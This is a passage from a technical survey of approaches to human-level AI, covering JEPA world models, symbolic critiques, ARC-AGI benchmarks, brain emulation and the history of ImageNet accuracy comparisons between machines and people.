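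Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that nobody fully understands why that trick works. They replaced it with a second term in the loss, which checks the spread of the embeddings along 1,024 random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve. Their model has only 15 million weights and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours.

### What V-JEPA can do

Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a small network on top of it for each test. On Something-Something v2, where the system has to identify an action mainly from how hands and objects move, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%. DINOv2, a strong encoder trained on still images, scored 50.7% under a similar procedure. On ImageNet, DINOv2 scored 86.1% and V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1%. Learning from video seems to have helped with motion and done little for naming objects. The comparison slightly favours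 V-JEPA 2, since its training data included unlabelled clips from the Something-Something collection.

Another test used videos from people's kitchens. V-JEPA 2 watched each video until one second before an action began, then made five guesses from 3,568 possible actions. Averaged over the kinds of action, its guesses included the right one 39.7% of the time. The previous best system, which was built around a language model and had eight times as many weights, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2 became less accurate when it had to predict further ahead.

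The robot experiment is closer to what LeCun has in mind. The team kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the arm's movements. To plan, the system encodes the current view and a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of 800 possible movements, samples new movements around the best ones, and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes the chosen movement, and the system plans again from the new view.

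Assran and colleagues compared it with Octo, which learned to imitate recorded robot actions, and with a planner based on Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. These are the success rates in one laboratory that did not appear in the robot training data, with ten attempts per task:

| System | Reach a position | Grasp cup | Grasp box | Move cup | Move box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
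| Cosmos | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Cosmos took four minutes to choose a movement and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, although V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many possibilities. V-JEPA 2 therefore evaluated each possibility about 150 times faster.

A gap of one or two successes in ten attempts means little, but the difference in moving the cup is too large to dismiss. That difference is weaker evidence about the principle, because the team thought nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, and a better-tuned version might do better. People also helped V-JEPA 2 by trying different camera positions until one worked, and by supplying intermediate pictures of the cup in the gripper and then near its destination. Without those pictures, the system would have had to plan much further ahead, and its errors build up with every step it predicts.

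Later versions have improved the scores slowly. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reached 77.7% on Something-Something v2 and 40.8% on the kitchen test, though the success rate for grasping rose by 20 points. VL-JEPA, which adds language, has 1.6 billion weights and, according to LeMagIT, matches systems with two billion while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. *H-JEPA* (2026) addresses planning at several levels of detail, which LeCun listed among the main open problems in 2022.

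The rolling ball also remains a problem. A predictor that gives only one answer cannot express "left or right" in embeddings any better than in pixels. The encoder could avoid the problem by discarding the direction, but a robot may need to know it. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version of JEPA that predicts a range of outcomes, but its designers have tested it only on toy problems.

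In May 2026, David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that a JEPA with the bell-curve term can recover the true variables behind its inputs, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) explains that the guarantee requires those variables to follow a bell curve and the data to cover the possible states fairly evenly. In a simulation of a two-jointed arm, the model's embeddings accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the training data covered the angles evenly, but never more than 50% when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. This is awkward for a method meant for robots, because a robot doing useful work spends most of its time in a narrow range of positions.

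### Symbols and causes

Marcus doesn't think better prediction will be enough. In an essay for Nautilus, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), he argued that deep learning is good at classifying what we perceive but is the wrong tool for thought in general. He thinks it lacks a way to represent variables. Someone who learns x = y + 2 can replace y with any number, including one they have never seen in an equation. Marcus calls attaching a value to a variable "binding", and thinks the mind could not work without it.

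He had tested simple networks on this in experiments published in 1998. One task was to copy a binary number, and every training example was even:

```
training    0010 → 0010     0110 → 0110     1010 → 1010
test        1111 → ?
```

Given 1111, people see that the rule is to copy the input and answer 1111, but the network answered 1110. It made this mistake because gradient descent changes a weight leaving an input in proportion to the value of that input. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the weights leaving that input never changed, and the network learned that the last output should always be 0.

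The network would copy the last digit correctly if it used the same weights for every digit, much as a convolutional network uses the same filter at every position. This repair is easy, but the designer has to know in advance that the digits should be treated alike, and Marcus wants a system that can discover and apply such rules by itself. Defenders of scaling would point out that more varied training data would also solve this particular problem.

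Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman broadened the criticism in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that people build causal models, which explain why things happen, and combine familiar parts into new ideas. Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A well-known deep learning system practised for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the professional player it was compared with, and still played badly.

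Later versions of the system scored much better, so the example's more lasting point is about changes of goal. A person told to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by as little as possible, can try at once because they understand how the game works. A network that has learned only which button leads to a high score has to be retrained. V-JEPA 2's robot planner partly avoids this problem, because changing the goal picture changes what it does without retraining. It has a limited causal model, since it predicts the effect of each movement, but nothing in it resembles an explicit symbol.

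The case for symbols is hard to refute because Marcus allows that a network might implement them. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that only networks containing something equivalent to operations on variables had succeeded in explaining language. If a large trained network now reasons well about abstract problems, he can say that it must have acquired the equivalent of symbols. He may be right, but then training can produce them and designers needn't build them in.

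### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet proposed his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). If two students get the same mark in an exam, one after ten hours of study and the other after ten thousand, both have the skill, but the first is better at learning. Similarly, a company can get a high score for its system by training it on enough examples of the task, but the score is then weak evidence of how the system would cope with a task nobody prepared it for.

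He designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to make it difficult to score well just by training on more data. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules involve concepts such as objects, symmetry and counting, and each puzzle is different. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest test, the best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search. Deep learning did not do well until 2024, when an entry that kept training on each puzzle during the test reached 53.5%.

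The foundation argues that this history supports Chollet. Language models became vastly larger between 2019 and 2024 but remained poor at the puzzles. Progress came when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering. However, the foundation calls this reasoning a second form of scaling, because the models do better when they use more compute on each problem.

Chollet's test then ran into the problem it was supposed to avoid. A program can check the answers to its puzzles, so a developer can generate millions of similar ones and train a model on them. The foundation suspects that this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of digits, the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colours for those digits, but the prompt had not mentioned them.

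### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People took a median of about eight minutes to complete a game. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A person picked at random would probably score well below 100%.

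The score depends on the number of actions a player needs. If h is the number used by roughly the median person who finished a level, and a is the number used by the machine, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the total, so finishing just the first level of every game at human speed would earn 6.7%. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

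Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember between moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress the record when it gets long.

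The foundation had good reasons to be suspicious of harnesses. In March it reported that one built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in such a result belongs to the people who wrote the harness, so the foundation originally planned to exclude harnesses from its official scores. It now publishes scores with and without harnesses, but still believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the minimal interface.

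Defenders of the higher figure rightly point out that hidden reasoning and compression are general features and contain no tips for playing these games. The people tested could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning after every move puts the model at a disadvantage they didn't have. On this point, the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, while the Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models.

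Either figure is evidence against the view that trained networks cannot learn unfamiliar games efficiently. Even the lower one is more than a hundred times the best score in March. With OpenAI's harness and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

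This counts against the forecast from Chollet's side more than against his definition. The score measures only what a player does after the game begins, so Astra could be efficient by this measure after training on far more data than any person consumes. Outsiders also can't check its training data for similar games, though the foundation designed the hidden games to be unlike the public ones. Efficiency can also be measured by cost. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 each, while human players received about $13 per attempt before bonuses. But prices can fall quickly, and a high price doesn't mean that a machine has failed to learn.

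ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most work outside a test. They also require very little vision, because the grids are coarse and the hard part is working out the rules.

### Extending deep learning or replacing it

All of these critics would keep trained networks. V-JEPA 2 consists of vision transformers that learn by gradient descent, and it improved with scale. Training on eleven times as many videos raised its average over six tests by 1.0 point, and going from 300 million weights to a billion added another 1.5. LeCun's plan for a complete intelligent system, summarized in *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), keeps every module differentiable so that backpropagation can compute slopes through all of them. So although he opposes scaling up language models, he is one of the strongest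 supporters of the claim that simple operations with learned weights are enough for vision.

Marcus proposed combining deep learning with symbols, and wrote that he did not want deep learning "replaced". Some researchers are building such hybrids. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), for example, combines a JEPA with learned and symbolic abstractions to plan long robot tasks. A system in which a network handles perception and a hand-written logic program does the reasoning would clearly go beyond deep learning.

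Astra is harder to classify. While playing, it invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs such as a maze solver and a model of how the guards moved. Marcus could fairly count this as evidence that abstract reasoning needs symbols. But Astra invented the notation on its own, which suggests that a network can learn to use symbols without a designer giving it a special module for them. The evidence from the programs is more mixed, since they ran on an interpreter that people had written.

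If every successful change counts as an extension of deep learning, the claim that deep learning is the route to strong AI becomes true of almost any future system that contains a trained network. It is more useful to ask whether progress required a new idea or only more compute, data and weights. Progress on ARC-AGI-1 required a new idea, because larger language models performed poorly until developers trained them to reason before answering. That supports the critics of pure scaling. But the new idea kept the same kind of network and the same way of adjusting its weights, so it gives little reason to expect that deep learning itself will be abandoned.

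## The case for learning from the brain or copying it

The critics discussed so far look for the missing principle in new training goals, symbols or tests, while other researchers look for it in the brain. Some want neuroscience to guide AI design, with engineers free to use whichever parts work. Others would copy a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, even if nobody understood how it thinks.

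### The brain as a source of ideas

James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist at MIT, uses vision research to argue for learning from the brain in *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018), an essay on the website of MIT's School of Science. He writes that engineers and neuroscientists each failed to explain seeing while they worked apart. Engineers wrote many algorithms that fell far short of human vision. Neuroscientists found that many neurons form layered networks and measured how those neurons respond to images, but the measurements alone did not reveal the brain's algorithm. In his account, researchers succeeded when they built layered networks whose units responded like real neurons and trained them on tasks that people do well, such as recognising an object from many angles.

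DiCarlo argues that many different algorithms could explain any one ability, so an engineer who ignores the brain would struggle to find the right one. Measurements of a working system narrow the search. He thinks vision is just one layer of intelligence and expects the same method to work on the others.

The history of computer vision supports him less clearly than he suggests. Convolutional networks borrowed ideas from the visual cortex, but the one that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 learned from labelled photographs, not brain recordings. The transformer took little from biology.

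Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a more modest case with Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They think neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and show that existing ones are worth pursuing. In their view, a technique is more likely to belong in a general intelligence if the brain uses it. One of their examples is replay. When a rat rests, its hippocampus reactivates patterns from recent experience. DeepMind's Atari-playing program similarly stored its recent experiences and trained on them again in random order, which made its learning more stable. Hassabis and colleagues treat biological plausibility as a guide rather than a requirement.

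It is hard to know which features of the brain to borrow. In his slides *Working towards human-level intelligence*, Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, proposes using a feature of the cortex if it matches something about the world's data and there is a computational reason for it. The layers of the visual cortex pass this test, since objects are made of parts that are made of smaller parts, and a system that learns a part once can reuse it. For the spikes that neurons use to signal, George puts question marks where the match and the reason would go.

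George also thinks the cortex is in a "magic middle" between too few built-in assumptions and too many. Its assumptions are general enough to work for sight, hearing and touch, but specific enough to allow fast learning. They also explain why people are bad at some tasks, such as recognising QR codes. Vicarious built a system on such assumptions to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, and it needed fewer than 1,000 training examples. That is impressively few, but reading CAPTCHAs is a narrow task, and the result doesn't show whether the same assumptions would help with the rest of vision.

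### What a genome can specify

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks AI researchers should pay more attention to what animals can do without learning. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), he points out that spiders are born ready to hunt and that a colt can walk within hours of birth, before either has had time to learn much from examples. Evolution supplied these skills by selecting genes that wire the brain for them.

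But the genome of an animal with a large brain cannot contain a full wiring diagram. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits and the whole genome about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes 37 bits, and the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. Listing the target of every synapse would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if it encoded nothing else. A small worm's genome does have room for a full wiring diagram, since listing the roughly 7,000 connections of the worm's 302 neurons would take about 63,000 bits and the genome holds about 200 million.

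Zador concludes that our genes must hold short rules for growing a brain. A convolutional filter is a short rule of this kind, since it applies the same few weights at every position in a picture. He suggests that the genome's limited capacity may even help, because short rules have to work in many situations.

The argument supports built-in structure, but the genome's size limits how much there can be. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes, nearly 500 times the capacity of the genome. Evolution therefore can't have built anything like a trained network into the genome.

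A supporter of scaling can reply that training takes the place of both evolution and individual learning, a comparison Zador makes himself. With enough data, a network may find useful rules on its own, as the vision transformer did when it learned which patches were neighbours. The dispute is then partly about whether it is easier to rediscover what evolution found by training networks or by studying animal brains. George complains in his slides that AI still relied on findings about the visual cortex from 1961, so finding useful rules in brains has been slow. Experiments can test the separate question of whether networks that resemble the brain more closely see better.

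### Copying without a theory

Emulation is meant to avoid the search for rules altogether. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap based on a workshop in Oxford. In their terms, a simulation only has to reproduce a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. But it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, while a true emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

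Emulation is attractive because its builders would not need a theory of intelligence. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If thinking depends on rhythms that spread across the cortex, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if nobody knew to look for them. Sandberg and Bostrom also argued that emulation has a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from theirs. A copy made for strong AI would only have to behave and learn as people in general do, without preserving a particular person's memories or personality.

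All this depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that finer details stop mattering below some level. Software that emulates an old computer has to reproduce the bits in the computer's memory but can ignore the electric currents behind them. A turbulent fluid has no such cut-off, so nobody can predict its large movements without modelling the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no cut-off either.

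In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from abstract mental functions down to quantum interactions between molecules. The consensus at the workshop behind the paper was that emulation would need a level between 4, which models each neuron's firing, and 6, which also models the concentrations of chemicals inside small compartments of the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders would also need some understanding of how the brain functions, to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

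### From tissue to a running model

Combining the roadmap with the 2025 report gives roughly these steps:

1. **Scan.** Researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so they have to record its activity first, while the animal is alive.
2. **Trace.** Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. People then correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram.
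3. **Assign properties.** Every cell and synapse needs numbers for how strongly it acts, how quickly it acts, and whether it excites or inhibits its target. Electron microscopes show little of the chemistry that determines these numbers.
4. **Simulate.** A computer updates the state of every neuron in small steps of time.
5. **Validate.** Researchers compare the model with recordings they held back, with the behaviour of the animal, and with what happens when they stimulate or silence particular cells.

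A common choice for the fourth step is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V follows

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

where V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest, and I is the input from other neurons, expressed as a voltage. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. In the simplest version, I is a weighted sum of incoming signals. An emulation would therefore also spend much of its time multiplying signals by stored weights, though it would take the connections from an animal.

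Scanning and tracing have improved fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a reconstructed neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome, finished in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. By September 2025, researchers had complete connectomes of several worms and of adult fruit flies. But no team had yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each firing.

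The worm shows how hard the third step is. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for about 40 years, but the State of Brain Emulation Report's website (2025) acknowledges sceptics' continuing complaint that there is "no convincing digital worm". One of the most advanced models covers 136 of the worm's neurons and reproduces a zigzag crawl towards food. Even worms of the same age can differ in up to 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much this matters for a model.

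### Copying an animal's vision

The fruit fly's visual system provides a better test of how useful a wiring diagram is. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part that detects motion. The visual system consists of repeating columns with similar cells and wiring, so they could reconstruct a small region and repeat it across 721 columns, producing a model with about 45,000 neurons.

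The team knew from the connectome which cells were connected and by how many synapses. Data on gene activity indicated which connections excite and which inhibit. The team still didn't know how strong a single synapse was, or how fast each type of cell reacted and what its resting voltage was. To find these values, it trained the model on clips from an animated film, adjusting the values until a small convolutional network could work out from the model's output how each point in the scene was moving.

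The trained model reproduced properties that earlier experiments had found in real flies. Some cells responded to brightening and others to dimming, and T4 and T5 cells preferred particular directions of motion. These results depended strongly on the right wiring and pattern of excitation and inhibition.

This is good evidence that a circuit's wiring determines much of what it does. It's weaker evidence that a brain could be copied without a theory of how it works, because the team had to know that the circuit detects motion before it could train the missing numbers. Nobody could specify a comparable training goal for most of the human brain. The experiment also used deep learning to fill the gaps in a copy of the brain, which suggests that the two approaches are less separate than their supporters sometimes imply.

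Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, led a project that relied less on knowing the goal. His team simulated more than 127,000 neurons from the fly connectome and fitted only one number, a strength shared by every synapse. They set it so that strongly stimulating the sugar-sensing cells would make a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. In 164 comparisons with experiments, the model was right 91% of the time. This is surprisingly good for such a crude model, but the main tests concerned feeding and grooming, and no neurons in the simulated brain fire until somebody stimulates it.

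The MICrONS consortium collected both activity and wiring from one mouse. It recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex over 14 sessions, then scanned a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The map it published in 2025 contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had corrected only about 1,700 of the axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output.

A companion model by Wang and colleagues (2025) is a deep network that predicts the activity of each recorded neuron from the film a mouse is watching, the position of its pupil and its running speed. The team trained it on 900 minutes of recordings. They then froze its central part and retrained the rest for new mice, which gave better predictions than training a separate network for each mouse. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms this is a simulation, because it matches the neurons' activity without reproducing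 their wiring. For now, training a deep network on recordings from a piece of visual cortex may be the best way to predict its activity. Such a network is useful for neuroscience, but building one is not a step in copying a brain.

### From 140,000 neurons to 86 billion

The number of neurons understates the gap between a fly's brain and a person's. Human neurons are much larger and have many more connections:

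| | Fruit fly brain | Human brain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 86 billion | about 610,000 |
| Synapses | 50 million | 100–1,000 trillion | 2–20 million |
| Volume | 0.04 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ | 30 million |
| Image data at 10 nm resolution | 80 terabytes | 2.4 zettabytes | 30 million |

Correcting the tracing also takes longer for each human neuron. People spent about 19 minutes on a fly neuron, but over 3.5 hours on a neuron in a sample of human cortex. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million years of full-time work. An advanced electron microscope scans at best about 200 million points per second, including downtime. A human brain contains 1.2 × 10^21 points at this resolution, so 10,000 such microscopes would need about 19 years to scan it.

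Better software could greatly reduce the cost. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and human correction another $7–21 billion. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest tracing methods make far fewer errors, so correcting a cubic-millimetre sample costs about as much as imaging it. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to $400–600 million.

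Recording activity may be the harder limit. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that anyone emulating a mouse or human brain will have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry. They propose to learn how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, and then apply this to larger brains. That would require a theory of how neurons work rather than a theory of intelligence, but nobody has that theory yet, and it might not carry over from a fly to a person.

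Researchers have been too optimistic about brain emulation before. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and aimed to build a digital rodent brain, produced useful tools, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now think human brain emulation will eventually happen, though it is probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so more money and staff could speed it up. Still, anyone who expects strong AI sooner than that has little reason to think it will come from emulation.

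Partial copies might be useful much earlier. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the project's publications, suggests using them to work out how evolution solved hard computational problems, which would make emulation a tool for DiCarlo's programme.

### How much computing a brain does

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The simplest method, which Dettmers attributes to Kurzweil, treats each signal crossing a synapse as one operation and multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate. Kurzweil used a rate of about 200 firings per second, but recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus often average between 0.5 and 4. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Depending on the figures used, the result ranges from 5 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^17 operations per second.

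Dettmers objects that this method leaves out the processing inside each neuron, especially the electrical spikes in its branches. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates show how much such details could matter. They put the requirement at about 10^18 operations per second for level 4 and 10^25 for level 6, so the range their workshop considered plausible covers a factor of ten million.

Joe Carlsmith asked how much computing it would take to match what the brain achieves, by whatever method, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thought 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 to 4 million operations per second for each simple model neuron in a mouse. Applying their figures to a human brain gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17:

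| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Synapses times firing rate | 5 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^17 |
| Matching the brain's abilities by any method (Carlsmith) | 10^15 |
| Mouse figures per neuron, applied to a human brain | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Level 4: firing of every neuron | 10^18 |
| Level 6: chemistry inside cells | 10^25 |

For simple model neurons, memory may be a bigger problem than arithmetic. Based on the same mouse figures, simulating a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, enough to fill the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the Nvidia chips that the report uses for comparison. A team led by Lu has already simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, and its wiring came from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide. It showed that a computer can handle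 a network of that size, but not that anyone knows enough about the brain to fill in the network's details.

### Aeroplanes and birds

Opponents of copying the brain often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Birds showed that flight was possible, but engineers used fixed wings and engines to build aircraft that fly faster and carry more. A bird has constraints that an aeroplane doesn't, such as having to grow from an egg. A brain has to grow from a 750-megabyte genome and run on about 20 watts, and much of its detail may exist to meet those constraints.

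This is a good answer to anyone who thinks strong AI requires emulation. It is less effective against people who only want guidance from neuroscience, because the Wright brothers got the idea of steering by twisting the wings partly from watching birds. When their gliders produced less lift than they expected from published figures, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. George draws on this history when he says that major breakthroughs in AI will need "wind-tunnel style research". He wants researchers to discover the principles that brains and machines share, just as aerodynamics applies to both birds and aeroplanes.

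No accepted theory explains intelligence as aerodynamics explains flight. Sandberg and Bostrom see this as a reason to copy the brain, since a faithful copy should work even if its builders don't know why. Defenders of deep learning can point out that scaling laws let them predict a large model's performance from smaller ones, much as engineers test model aircraft in a wind tunnel, but a scaling law describes one kind of system and can't show that a different kind would do no better.

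The analogy with flight also makes machines look slightly better than they are. An aeroplane outperforms a bird at the few things it was built for, but it can't land on a twig or catch an insect in the air. Human-level vision and strong AI both require that kind of breadth. Flight shows that deep learning could succeed without copying the brain, but we can only find out whether it has by testing what the machines can see.

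## Whether machines name objects as accurately as people

The best-known evidence that machines can see as well as people comes from the ImageNet contest. Each system must name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories that include cowboy boots, mosques and more than 120 breeds of dog. The test uses 100,000 photographs that the organisers kept out of the training data.

Contest results are usually reported as top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of the system's five guesses matches ImageNet's label. Allowing five guesses makes the test fairer because each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several objects. With a single guess, a system that correctly named a keyboard in a photograph labelled "mouse" would be marked wrong.

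The winning entries up to 2014 appear in Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, and the 2015 figure in *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017):

| Year | Winning system | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Residual network | 3.6% |

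Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million weights, at the University of Toronto. A version with extra training data had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. In Microsoft's residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so the block only has to learn a correction. This let the designers train much deeper networks than before.

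### Where the human figure came from

Early in 2015, He and colleagues reported an error of 4.94% on this test in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, compared with 5.1% for people. As far as they knew, this was the first published result to beat people on the test. They added that it did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

The human error rate of 5.1% came from one annotator, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, averaging about one a minute. Russakovsky's team built a web page for the task that showed each photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same 1,500 photographs wrong, and a human lead that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Another annotator, who had practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258 and got 12.0%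 wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's error rate on those pictures.

A sample of 1,500 photographs is also too small to support the comparison with He's network. Sampling error gives the human score a range of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, while the network's advantage of 0.16 points amounts to two or three photographs.

The annotator made 76 mistakes. Of these, 28 came from failing to tell apart similar kinds of dog, monkey, snake or bird. In another 18, the annotator hadn't thought of the right category, though it was usually obvious once somebody pointed out that it was on the list. Four more came from having too few examples. For instance, somebody who has seen only black Kelpies may wrongly rule out a brown one.

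Without the 46 mistakes about similar animals and forgotten categories, the human error rate would have been 2%, lower than the residual network's 3.6%. That comparison favors people, since it doesn't remove any of the network's mistakes. But only 7 of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved similar species, while about 22 involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem. The annotator made no mistakes for that reason.

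Although the test was unfair to people in some ways, it also helped them. Few people would study 500 photographs first or spend a minute on each answer, and somebody with no practice would probably have done much worse. Machines had probably overtaken most people at ImageNet's task by 2015. But the task rewards knowing a catalogue of 1,000 names, and a person can see a dog without knowing its breed.

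### New photographs and better labels

Researchers might also have tuned the networks to one set of test photographs over years of competition. Vision algorithms are normally tested on data from the same source as their training data, and Yuille and Kersten note that they generally perform poorly on data from other sources.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could to produce a new test set of 10,000 photographs, called ImageNetV2. Networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original. The networks that did best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too, so the competition had produced real progress, but the scores had overstated how well the networks would handle slightly different pictures.

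The labels were a separate problem. ImageNet's organisers had searched the web for each category's name, then asked online workers whether each photograph contained the object. Tsipras and colleagues, in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), found that this question led workers to accept too many labels. For more than 70% of photographs, workers accepted some other label at least half as often as the official one.

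In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), Stock and Cissé checked how many good answers had counted as errors under the official labels. They showed online workers the photographs that a 101-layer residual network had misnamed, along with its guesses. When the workers could overrule the official label, the network's top-5 error fell from 6.44% to 1.94%. This probably overcorrects a little, because approving a suggested answer is easier than coming up with one, and nobody regraded the human annotator in the same way.

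In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the validation set, the 50,000 photographs used for most published scores. People reviewed labels suggested by several networks, and a photograph could have more than one correct label. By the new labels, recent networks had improved much less than the official scores suggested, because part of the apparent progress had come from learning ImageNet's labelling habits. This is compatible with Stock and Cissé's finding that the official labels made networks look less accurate than they were, since labels can understate accuracy and still exaggerate how fast it is improving.

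Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a much better comparison with people. Over a year, trained people relabelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, allowing several correct labels for each. Five trained people then took the full test with 1,000 categories. Only the newest networks of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people outperformed the best network by 4% on ImageNet and 10% on ImageNetV2.

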